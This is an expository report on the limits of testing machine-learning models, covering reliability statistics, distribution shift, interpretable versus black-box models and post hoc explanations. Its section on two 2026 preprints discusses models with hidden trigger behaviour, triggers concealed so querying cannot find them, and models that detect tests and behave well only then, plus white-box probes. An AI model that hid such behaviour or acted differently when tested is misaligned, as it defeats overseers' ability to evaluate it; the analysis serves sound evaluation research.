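Suppose a tester knows that a function has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and five inputs, each between 0 and 1. She wants to know its output everywhere to within 0.1. Testing one point tells her the output accurately enough at every point within 0.01 of it, because 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Each test therefore covers a five-dimensional cube with sides of 0.02. It takes 50 of these cubes to get from 0 to 1 in each direction, so she needs 50⁵ tests, or about 312 million. However she placed them, fewer tests would leave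 a gap in which the function could rise or fall by more than 0.1.

If a function has five inputs and each can take 50 values, testing every combination takes about five minutes at a million tests a second. With twenty inputs, there are 50²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁴, and testing them all would take around 3 × 10²⁰ years. Even a small photograph supplies thousands of inputs.

When a function has few inputs, a limit on its slope can turn test results into a guarantee. For example, the sine network could be tested at the midpoints of a thousand equal intervals from −π/2 to π/2. Suppose the largest error found is 0.003 and the network's slope always stays between −2 and 2. Sine's slope never exceeds 1, so the difference between the network and sine changes by at most 3 times the change in x. Every point in the range is within 0.0016 of a test point, so the error is at most 0.003 + 3 × 0.0016,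 or about 0.008, which isn't much worse than the polynomial's 0.0047.

But the tests can't establish the limit on the slope. They may show that the slope reaches at least 2 somewhere, but the function could always be steeper between two test points. Someone who has the weights can calculate an upper limit, though for a large network it may be too high to be useful.

These are worst-case counts, given what the tester knows. In practice a function may depend heavily on only a few of its inputs, and photographs are a tiny part of all the images that a camera could in theory produce. A tester who knows such facts often needs far fewer tests. But she has to learn them somehow, and testing a few thousand points can't establish that they hold everywhere.

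### What a clean run of tests establishes

Testers usually want to know how often a system fails, which is much easier than finding out what it does on every input. Let p be the probability that the system fails on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The probability that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For large n, the chance of a clean run of n tests is 5% when the true failure rate p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

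After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. This limit is the same whether the system has a million possible inputs or 10³⁰, so even a fairly short test of an image classifier can be useful. But if people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day, and we can't learn from the test which inputs cause them.

This method can verify some safety requirements. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ each time the reactor needed it. About 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would be enough to support that figure with 95% confidence. The same work gives 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour as an example of a requirement for aircraft flight control.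 Supporting that figure with the same confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies of the system at once would shorten the wait, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center treated the software as a black box and considered a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. If the software only just met that requirement, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

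The two researchers looked for ways to shorten the testing. If a system receives only one input a day in use, testers can feed it inputs much faster than that. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to about 1.3 years. But a flight-control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, so this approach would save little time.

Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from a record of repairs. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment they used, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend for this program and five others to estimate how long testing would take to reach the required reliability. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending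 on the program. They quote the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, who called such techniques "useless in the face of such ultra-high reliability requirements."

A different calculation gives the same figures that Rushby used for airliners. Suppose a tester has no idea what the failure rate is and starts by treating every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another s hours is

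t / (t + s)

After 100,000 hours without a failure, the software therefore has a 50% chance of running another 100,000 hours without one, and about a one in 10,000 chance of running a billion. A tester who began with good reasons to think that the software had no serious faults could expect much better odds, but most of her confidence would come from those reasons and little from the tests.

Driving lies between the nuclear and aviation examples. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A large commercial fleet can cover this distance, although the public has to share the road with it in the meantime. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal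 crash.

### When use differs from the tests

Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out as hardware does. A program either meets its specification or it doesn't, and the only randomness is in the inputs it receives from the outside world. Its failure rate therefore depends on the source of those inputs as well as on the program, and can change when the source changes even if the program stays the same.

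The 3/n rule therefore assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. Software reliability researchers call this operational testing, which Littlewood and Wright describe as generating test cases with the same statistical properties as those the software will meet in real operation. They also explain that after a failure in safety-critical work, engineers must normally find and remove the fault, then decide how long the next failure-free run has to be. This decision is harder for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one answer can change many others.

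Machine-learning developers often take a simpler approach. They collect one set of data, train on most of it and keep the rest for testing. The test examples therefore resemble the training examples, but both may differ from the inputs the network receives later. If developers repeatedly use the same test set to choose between versions of a network, they also tend to pick a version that happens to do well on that set, so its score is no longer an independent measurement.

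A learned function can fail when its inputs change, as Dean Pomerleau found in 1991. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how he taught a neural network to steer a Humvee when he was a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University. On each trip he drove for a few minutes while a computer took in camera images of the road and recorded his steering. Then he let it drive. This seemed to work well until the Humvee came to a bridge and veered off without warning, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to prevent a crash.

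Pomerleau's network had been using the grass beside the road to tell which way the road went, and the appearance of the bridge disrupted its steering. On roads with grassy edges, "follow the road" and "keep between the strips of grass" lead to the same steering. More tests on such roads would have supported both rules equally well.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Several different functions fit the data and pass the tests, and training may produce any of them, depending on details such as the random starting weights. For example, a tester who stays between −π/2 and π/2 and accepts errors of 0.005 can't tell whether a sealed box contains sine or its polynomial, although the two are far apart at 2π.

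Pomerleau still explained the swerve through black-box testing. He couldn't read the rule off the network's weights, but he found it by showing the network many different images and recording its responses. Inputs chosen to separate one explanation from another can reveal far more than another thousand ordinary drives. But the tester has to think of the right explanation, and Pomerleau started looking only after the network had nearly caused an accident.

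Some failures are even harder to think of in advance. Scientific American also reports that in 2014 a team led by Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, found that networks could confidently misread patterns that mean nothing to people. A network might take wiggly lines for a starfish, or black and yellow stripes for a school bus. The same patterns fooled networks trained on other data. Tests on ordinary photographs would include almost no such images, so the measured failure rate would barely reflect them. That rate may be a good enough guide for sorting holiday pictures, but not when someone has a reason to look for images that fool the system.

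### Two results from 2026

Two preprints from February 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to safety tests of AI models. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves badly only on certain "trigger" inputs, which are rare in testing and common in use. A tester wants to estimate the model's risk in use, meaning its average loss, where loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad an output is. The result uses four quantities:

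- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the highest share of test inputs that are triggers.
- δ is the lowest share of inputs in use that are triggers.
- L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs.

If the tester draws inputs at random from the test distribution and sees only the outputs, then for at least one of two possible models, one safe and one unsafe, the average error of the estimate will be at least

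(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares the two models, which give identical outputs except on triggers. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that all m tests miss the triggers, when each test has probability ε of including one. If they all miss, the tester can't tell the models apart, but their risks differ by at least δL, so any single estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. When mε is at most 1/6, the formula gives an error of at least 5δL/24.

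One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow, bought by somebody who drives only in a snowy region. Suppose one test drive in 10,000 is snowy, and the car makes a serious mistake on half its snowy trips but on no others. After 1,000 random test drives, there is about a 90% chance that none was snowy. The bound then means that the tester's estimate will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average, either for this car or for one that is safe in snow. The tester would need about 30,000 random drives for a 95% chance of including at least one in snow.

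The same example also shows a limit of the result. A tester who knows that customers will drive in snow doesn't have to wait for snow to turn up at random. She can take the car somewhere snowy and may find the problem within a few trips. Srivastava has a second bound for testers who choose each input in the light of earlier answers:

(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

This one contains ε where the first has δ, which makes it much weaker. With the same numbers for the car, it guarantees only an error of about one in 100,000. The proof uses triggers with no pattern that a tester could exploit, and on average such triggers are as rare in use as in testing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody could still hide a trigger that is common in use but practically impossible to find by querying. A model that detects tests could also behave well only during them.

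Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can establish about a language model's alignment, roughly whether it follows the norms its makers intended in all situations. He calls a hypothesis about the model verifiable under a set of tests only if every other hypothesis predicts a different probability for at least one possible test result. If the model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, good results can fit several hypotheses, so the tests narrow down the possibilities without identifying which is true. This is much like Moore's theorem, with probabilities in place of fixed outputs.

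Neither preprint shows that ordinary trained models have such hidden behaviour. Srivastava says that his bounds come from worst-case models and don't imply that typical models are like them. Santos-Grueiro considers tests valuable for finding violations and measuring how well a model complies under the tested conditions, but he objects to treating compliance in a test as proof of how the model will behave everywhere.

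### What looking inside adds

Srivastava also argues that white-box access gets around the limits on black-box testing. His tester uses a probe, a separate detector that examines the model's internals and reports whether a given input is a trigger. The probe can make mistakes. Its specificity, α₀, is the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone, and its sensitivity, α₁, is the share of triggers that it catches. Its quality is

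γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and one that guesses at random has a quality of 0. To estimate the risk to within ε_R, with at most a probability η of missing by more, Srivastava claims that it is enough to have

(18 / (γ²ε_R²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from actual use and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, and an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this comes to about 49,000 of each.

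The theorem assumes that the tester has a probe and knows the rates α₀ and α₁, which the estimate uses to correct for the probe's mistakes. The obvious way to measure these rates is to try the probe on inputs already known to be triggers or non-triggers, but a tester who has a good collection of triggers has already solved much of the problem.

The correction also seems to be wrong. Suppose 10% of inputs in use are triggers, the model always fails on them and never fails otherwise, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The true risk is 10%, but if the tester applies the correction to inputs from use, the formulas give about 1.2%, however many inputs she has. A different correction might fix this, but the current proof doesn't support the claimed number of samples.

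Even a corrected version would not fairly compare white-box and black-box testing, because only the white-box tester gets inputs from actual use. A black-box tester who also had those inputs, and could score the model's outputs, could average the losses. About 740 inputs would be enough for the same accuracy and confidence without any probe, by a standard inequality that Srivastava uses elsewhere in the paper.

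## Does giving up the black box cost accuracy?

If people could read the model, a tester wouldn't have to rely on inputs and outputs alone. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well, so a hospital that insisted on one would miss more tumours. Leo Breiman, the statistician Norvig sided with against Chomsky, made the best-known case for this view. He worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980, and many of his clients wanted predictions, such as the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles.

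Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a formula for how nature produced the data, often a simple weighted sum, and estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers. He thought many of them mistook conclusions about their formulas for conclusions about nature, without checking how well the formulas predicted anything.

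### Trees and forests

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. In the late 1970s he used one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One of its questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman didn't point this out, but as he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet.

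Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction. His preferred method was the random forest, which grows perhaps a hundred trees and lets them vote. Each tree learns from a slightly different random sample of the data and chooses each question from a random selection of the variables. A person can read any one of the trees, but it is very hard to work out why a hundred of them voted as they did, so forests got an F for interpretability. They made fewer errors on every data set in his comparison, including these five:

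| Task | Errors of a single tree | Errors of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

The forest made nearly three-quarters fewer errors than the single tree on letters, but only about 4% fewer on diabetes. A letter can nearly always be identified by its shape, whereas eight facts about a patient leave a lot of uncertainty about diabetes.

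Breiman also compared a random forest with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4% of patients and the forest for 12.3%. Predicting that everyone would survive would have been wrong for 20.6%, so Breiman concluded that the regression had extracted little from the data.

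The forest's advantage comes to about eight patients, and it shrinks when the regression uses fewer variables. Breiman reported that logistic regression with a single variable, the twelfth of the nineteen, had an error rate of 15.7%. That was lower than the full regression's error rate and closed a third of the gap with the forest.

Breiman concluded from comparisons like these that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, for example by shuffling one variable's values and seeing how much worse the predictions became.

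### The statisticians' replies

In one of the replies the journal printed, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice when the cases to predict closely resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But he noted that people often want predictions for quite different conditions. His examples included the course of a new epidemic and the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed that a model built on scientific knowledge was reasonable in these cases, though he thought Cox saw too few uses for algorithmic models.

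Brad Efron distrusted the comparisons. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones because researchers can easily choose favourable examples by accident, or put more effort into tuning the new method. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticise, and that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office only needs to read handwritten addresses correctly, but the hepatitis researchers also wanted to understand the disease.

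Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept the equations of general relativity even though they are harder than Newton's. The comparison doesn't help him much, because general relativity is documented and physicists can derive its consequences for situations nobody has observed. It is much harder to derive anything similar from a hundred decision trees that vote on each prediction.

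Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac and Co., had evidence against the Occam dilemma. His company used scorecards, which add up points for facts about a customer. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 such facts performed equally well on the test sample, and making them more complicated didn't help. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman called this an exception.

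### Rudin's case

Rudin thinks Hoadley's finding is typical. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data, where each input already means something, such as an age or a number of missed payments. She writes that once such data have been carefully prepared, complex models and much simpler ones often show no significant difference in performance. By 2018 she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, although she had worked on many in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

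Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. A program called CORELS learned the model from Florida data. The whole model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, its rates of false alarms and missed arrests were about the same as those of COMPAS.

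The list is also less vulnerable to data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for a model that needs three.

But COMPAS is weak evidence about learned black boxes, because experts designed it and, according to Rudin, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret model to get this level of accuracy. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, which found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted re-arrest about equally well, for many definitions of re-arrest and many types of crime.

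A 2018 credit industry competition tested this more directly. Hoadley's old company, by then called FICO, required entrants to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data.

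Their entry was an additive model, which has the form

score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve for one input that anybody can plot to see how the score changes with that input. In a linear model every curve has to be a straight line, so a linear model of re-arrest has to lower the risk by the same amount for every year of age, whereas in an additive model the risk can fall and then level off. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that Breiman saw a conflict because he thought of simple models as linear models or trees from CART, a program he had helped create in 1984.

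CART chooses questions by rules of thumb, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. Breiman's table therefore compares forests with CART's trees, not with the best possible ones. CORELS instead searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but theorems let the program rule out huge numbers of lists at once. The program found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

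Rudin also argues that a readable model can lead to better accuracy. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using data that included electrical records from the 1880s and dispatchers' typed notes. The algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the question. These changes improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms had.

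### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may be within 1% of the best one. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

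Breiman used the effect against data modellers, who could each find a well-fitting formula and reach opposite conclusions about nature. Rudin uses it against his Occam dilemma. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model in the class with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error people are willing to accept. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of f*'s.

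The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If it is large, it may contain every function within some distance of a complex model that fits well. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones, so there may be a simple function within that distance, and it would then be nearly as accurate as the best model.

The sine function shows how this works. Suppose a model is good enough if it stays within 0.1 of sin x between −π/2 and π/2. The polynomial x − x³/6 qualifies, because it is never off by more than about 0.075. The simpler function x does not, because it is off by 0.57 at the ends. If the limit is 0.001 instead, both fail, and so does the longer polynomial from the start of the report.

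Finding many accurate models does not by itself show that a simple one exists. Breiman's 32 networks might all have been complicated. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) treats a large Rashomon set as evidence of a simpler accurate model only "under suitable assumptions". The important assumption is that simple functions approximate the complex ones closely enough.

### What noise has to do with it

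Rudin and her colleagues think that large Rashomon sets usually come from noise, which here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two prisoners may have the same age and the same number of prior offences, but only one of them finds a job after release. Semenova and colleagues describe how this leads to simpler models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
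2. Models then do worse on new cases than on their training data, because some of what they learned was chance.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on data they held back, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best, so a still simpler one may be among them.

They prove parts of this under stated assumptions and support the fourth step with experiments on 19 data sets. In another experiment, they added noise to four real data sets and used cross-validation, a standard way of testing on held-back data, to choose the size of a decision tree. The chosen trees got smaller as the noise increased.

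A small calculation shows why noise has this effect. Suppose a complex model is wrong 5% of the time and a simple one 10% of the time. If one outcome in five is then flipped at random, the complex model will appear to be wrong 23% of the time and the simple one 26%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. With 500 test cases, the typical chance error in each measured error rate also grows from about one point to about two. The complex model's advantage is therefore both smaller and harder to detect.

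Rudin expects interpretable models to do as well as any others on noisy problems, such as predicting crime or illness. In problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, the input determines the answer, and she accepts that huge neural networks perform best. Breiman's table fits this division fairly well, since the forest improved accuracy enormously in recognising letters and hardly at all in predicting diabetes.

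The division isn't exact, because the amount of noise depends on what people record. If a hospital adds scans to a table of ages and blood pressures, some of the apparent randomness may disappear, and a complex model may use the extra information. Noise also matters less with more data. In the calculation above, five million test cases would reduce the chance error to about 0.02 points, and a three-point gap would be easy to see.

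Rudin counts language among the problems without noise, but the earlier words in a sentence rarely determine the next one. Language models can still pick up very complicated patterns because they learn from so much text.

The argument, like the universal approximation theorem, is about whether a suitable model exists, and somebody still has to find it. Rudin acknowledges that finding a good interpretable model takes more computing and expertise than training a black box, but she thinks this is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious. Models in the same Rashomon set can also give different predictions for inputs unlike the data, which is a reason to prefer one that people can check.

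### The asthma error

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But when the researchers read the rules that another program had produced, they found that it had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying.

The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients without asthma. A model that didn't account for this treatment could have led doctors to send them home. The researchers didn't use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

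Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that included some terms for pairs of inputs. The model predicted about as well as the best opaque methods they tried. It also treated asthma as protective, but this time doctors could see the error on a graph and remove the term.

Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care. A model that rated asthma as protective would have scored better than one that didn't, even though it would have been more dangerous to use. Losing a little accuracy can therefore be an improvement if that accuracy came from a pattern that will disappear once doctors start using the model.

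### Recent benchmarks for tables of data

Much of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects, so independent comparisons are useful. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) created *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data (data in rows and columns). They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept only 51, rejecting those such as data generated by a fixed formula or data that didn't come from a real prediction problem. Their first comparison covered 16 types of model, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern additive model of the kind that Caruana helped develop.

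TabArena ranks models by Elo rating. A default random forest is rated 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten data sets for every one it loses. The EBM, tuned and averaged over several versions, reached 1,292, and the best model reached 1,569.

On these ratings, the EBM would beat a default version of Breiman's forest on about 84% of data sets, but the best model would beat the EBM on about 83%. This is strong evidence that readable models have improved a great deal since 2001 but still usually lose to the best opaque ones.

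Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size. TabArena therefore also reports how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each data set is than a given model's. The figure was 14.4% for the EBM and 6.4% for the leader. Very roughly, the leader's error was less than a tenth lower than the EBM's, as if it got a little over 90 cases wrong where the EBM got 100 wrong. The EBM's score also came from an average of several versions, which is harder to read than a single version.

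Tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables, have since moved to the top of the rankings. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained entirely on artificial tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. A user gives it a table of cases with known outcomes and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. A hospital using it would have even less to inspect than with a forest of decision trees, because there is no separate model of its own patients.

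TabAbax came 11th of 99 entries on TabArena, with a rating of 1,676. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), another developer's report, gives ratings of 1,904 for its own model and 1,998 for a competitor, LimiX-2-1016. Ratings depend on which models are in the competition, so the EBM's 2025 rating isn't directly comparable with these, but the gap has probably widened.

TabArena splits its data sets at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 data sets, also includes tests on later dates or new groups. Cheng and colleagues report that pretrained models lead there too, so the models' advantage isn't limited to random splits. Both 2026 reports come from developers with a model to promote, and Efron's warning about new methods applies to them.

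These results weaken the claim that black boxes gain nothing on structured data. They don't refute Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions, since she objects to comparisons on fixed data sets. In her manhole project, people improved the data because they understood the model, and a benchmark with fixed data excludes such improvements. A benchmark also wouldn't penalise a model for treating asthma as protective.

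### Images and language

The evidence for a trade-off is much stronger when the inputs have no meaning by themselves. One pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a sparrow, so fitting a separate curve to each pixel would be useless. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) point out that researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, and that networks that learned their own features then did far better.

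Rudin thinks that if a black box can use a hidden pattern, an interpretable model might be able to use it too. Crook and colleagues doubt this for complex domains. They argue that large language models write coherent text because they have learned subtle dependencies between words that nobody can state simply. Decades of failure with simpler methods don't prove that those methods will never work, but they are a good reason not to assume that an equally accurate simple model exists.

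Designers can still make part of a network readable. Rudin's colleagues built one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities to choose a species. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A user can see which comparisons led to the answer, although a deep network still determines what counts as similar.

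Hewitt and colleagues applied a similar design to language in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). They gave each word several fixed vectors, lists of numbers that often correspond to different senses of the word. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors, so people can inspect a sense and change its effect. It matched a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, but needed more parameters, and an ordinary opaque network still chose the weights.

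*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, describes models that pass text through a layer of named concepts before classifying it. They classified text almost as well as ordinary models, but this task is much easier than writing a program or answering open questions. Other researchers have trained transformers, the usual networks for language, with nearly all their weights set to zero, which makes them easier to trace but less capable for their size. Nobody has shown that any of these designs can match today's strongest language models, so for general-purpose language, the performance lost by making a model readable is still large and hard to measure.

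### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasting allows an unusually direct comparison, because a physics-based system and a learned one forecast the same weather every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run a system that divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change. Since February 2025 it has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on decades of past weather.

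Forecasters score both physics-based and learned weather models by comparing their forecasts with what happened. One common score uses the height at which air pressure falls to about half its sea-level value, which shows where large weather systems are. When ECMWF launched the AIFS, its learned model, it reported that the AIFS did better than physics-based forecasts on many such measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The AIFS also needs far less computing to produce a forecast. ECMWF kept its physics-based model, which works on a finer grid and predicts some quantities that the AIFS doesn't.

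The two systems aren't independent. The AIFS learned from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists made by combining observations with a physics-based model, and it starts each forecast from a description of the current atmosphere produced in a similar way. The older system is only partly derived from physics. Clouds are often smaller than its grid boxes, so it represents them with simplified formulas that scientists have adjusted to match observations.

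Average scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares ECMWF's physics-based forecasts with learned models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind that broke previous records. The physics-based forecasts had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. The learned models tended to forecast less extreme weather than occurred, and this error grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

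For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the neural network FourCastNet with and without the strongest cyclones, those in Categories 3 to 5. Both kinds were about equally good at forecasting global weather, but the version trained without the strongest cyclones forecast Category 5 storms as weaker than they were.

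The network did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin. It then had some skill at predicting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So learned models can apply patterns from one region to another, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to predict storms stronger than any in their training data.

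These studies support Cox's distinction between predicting under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A physics-based model uses laws of motion that still hold during a record heatwave, while a network relies only on the examples it was trained on. The studies tested particular networks, and later ones may do better. For now, a forecaster can use both kinds of model and be more careful with the network when the weather approaches a record.

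### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict well even in a field where the law is short and well known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. All of these paths follow from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

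To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, then used a program that searches for formulas to describe its outputs. The program didn't recover Newton's law. It produced formulas that made no physical sense and that differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The network may have learned many local regularities that work for orbits like those in its training data. This is fine if people only want to predict how such orbits continue. But an engineer who knows Newton's law can also work out the path of a spacecraft, and the network's predictions don't provide a reliable way to do that.

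The experiment shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a model has learned the law behind them. It leaves open whether any network can learn a physical law, and whether this one contained some trace of it.

### The price for each kind of task

For noisy tables with meaningful columns, such as credit records or criminal histories, a readable model will probably be only a little less accurate than a black box, and sometimes just as accurate. People can measure the difference on their own data by training both. Rudin has suggested requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender could then see whether it was giving up readability for a gain in accuracy of five percentage points or a tenth of a point.

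The best tabular models are more accurate than readable ones, so the readable model won't always be the better choice. An online shop predicting which customers will return can reasonably take the extra accuracy. A hospital has more reason to accept a slightly higher measured error if a readable model lets doctors find mistakes like the asthma rule.

Refusing black boxes would currently mean giving up much of what image and general-purpose language systems can do. In weather forecasting and other fields with well-tested equations, a learned model can be more accurate than an equation-based one on ordinary days and less accurate in conditions that nobody has recorded. Comparing the two kinds requires a separate test on rare events, because an average score can hide the cases where the equations are most useful.

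## Do explanations make a black box analysable?

A hospital that wants the accuracy of a black box could keep it and add post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. If a network rated a pneumonia patient as low-risk mainly because she had asthma, an explanation might let her doctor notice. Rudin doubts that accuracy often requires a black box, and thinks that explaining one is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions.

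The two standard methods are LIME and SHAP. Both produce a short list of inputs with a number beside each, and can work by querying the model, without access to its weights.

### LIME fits a simple model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. One of their examples was a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain how it classified one post, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a weighted sum g, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, that makes this total as small as possible:

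Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. LIME also limits g to a few words so that a person can read it.

The classifier was right about 94% of the posts held back for testing. But LIME showed that it had classified one post using words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

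An explanation of this kind holds only near one input. If LIME were applied to the sine network close to x = π/2, it would fit an almost flat line, from which a user could conclude that x has no effect, even though sine falls from 1 to 0 between π/2 and π. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model bends sharply even near the chosen input. They suggest reporting how well g matches f on the altered copies, which gives the user another error measured on a sample, but still no bound on the error.

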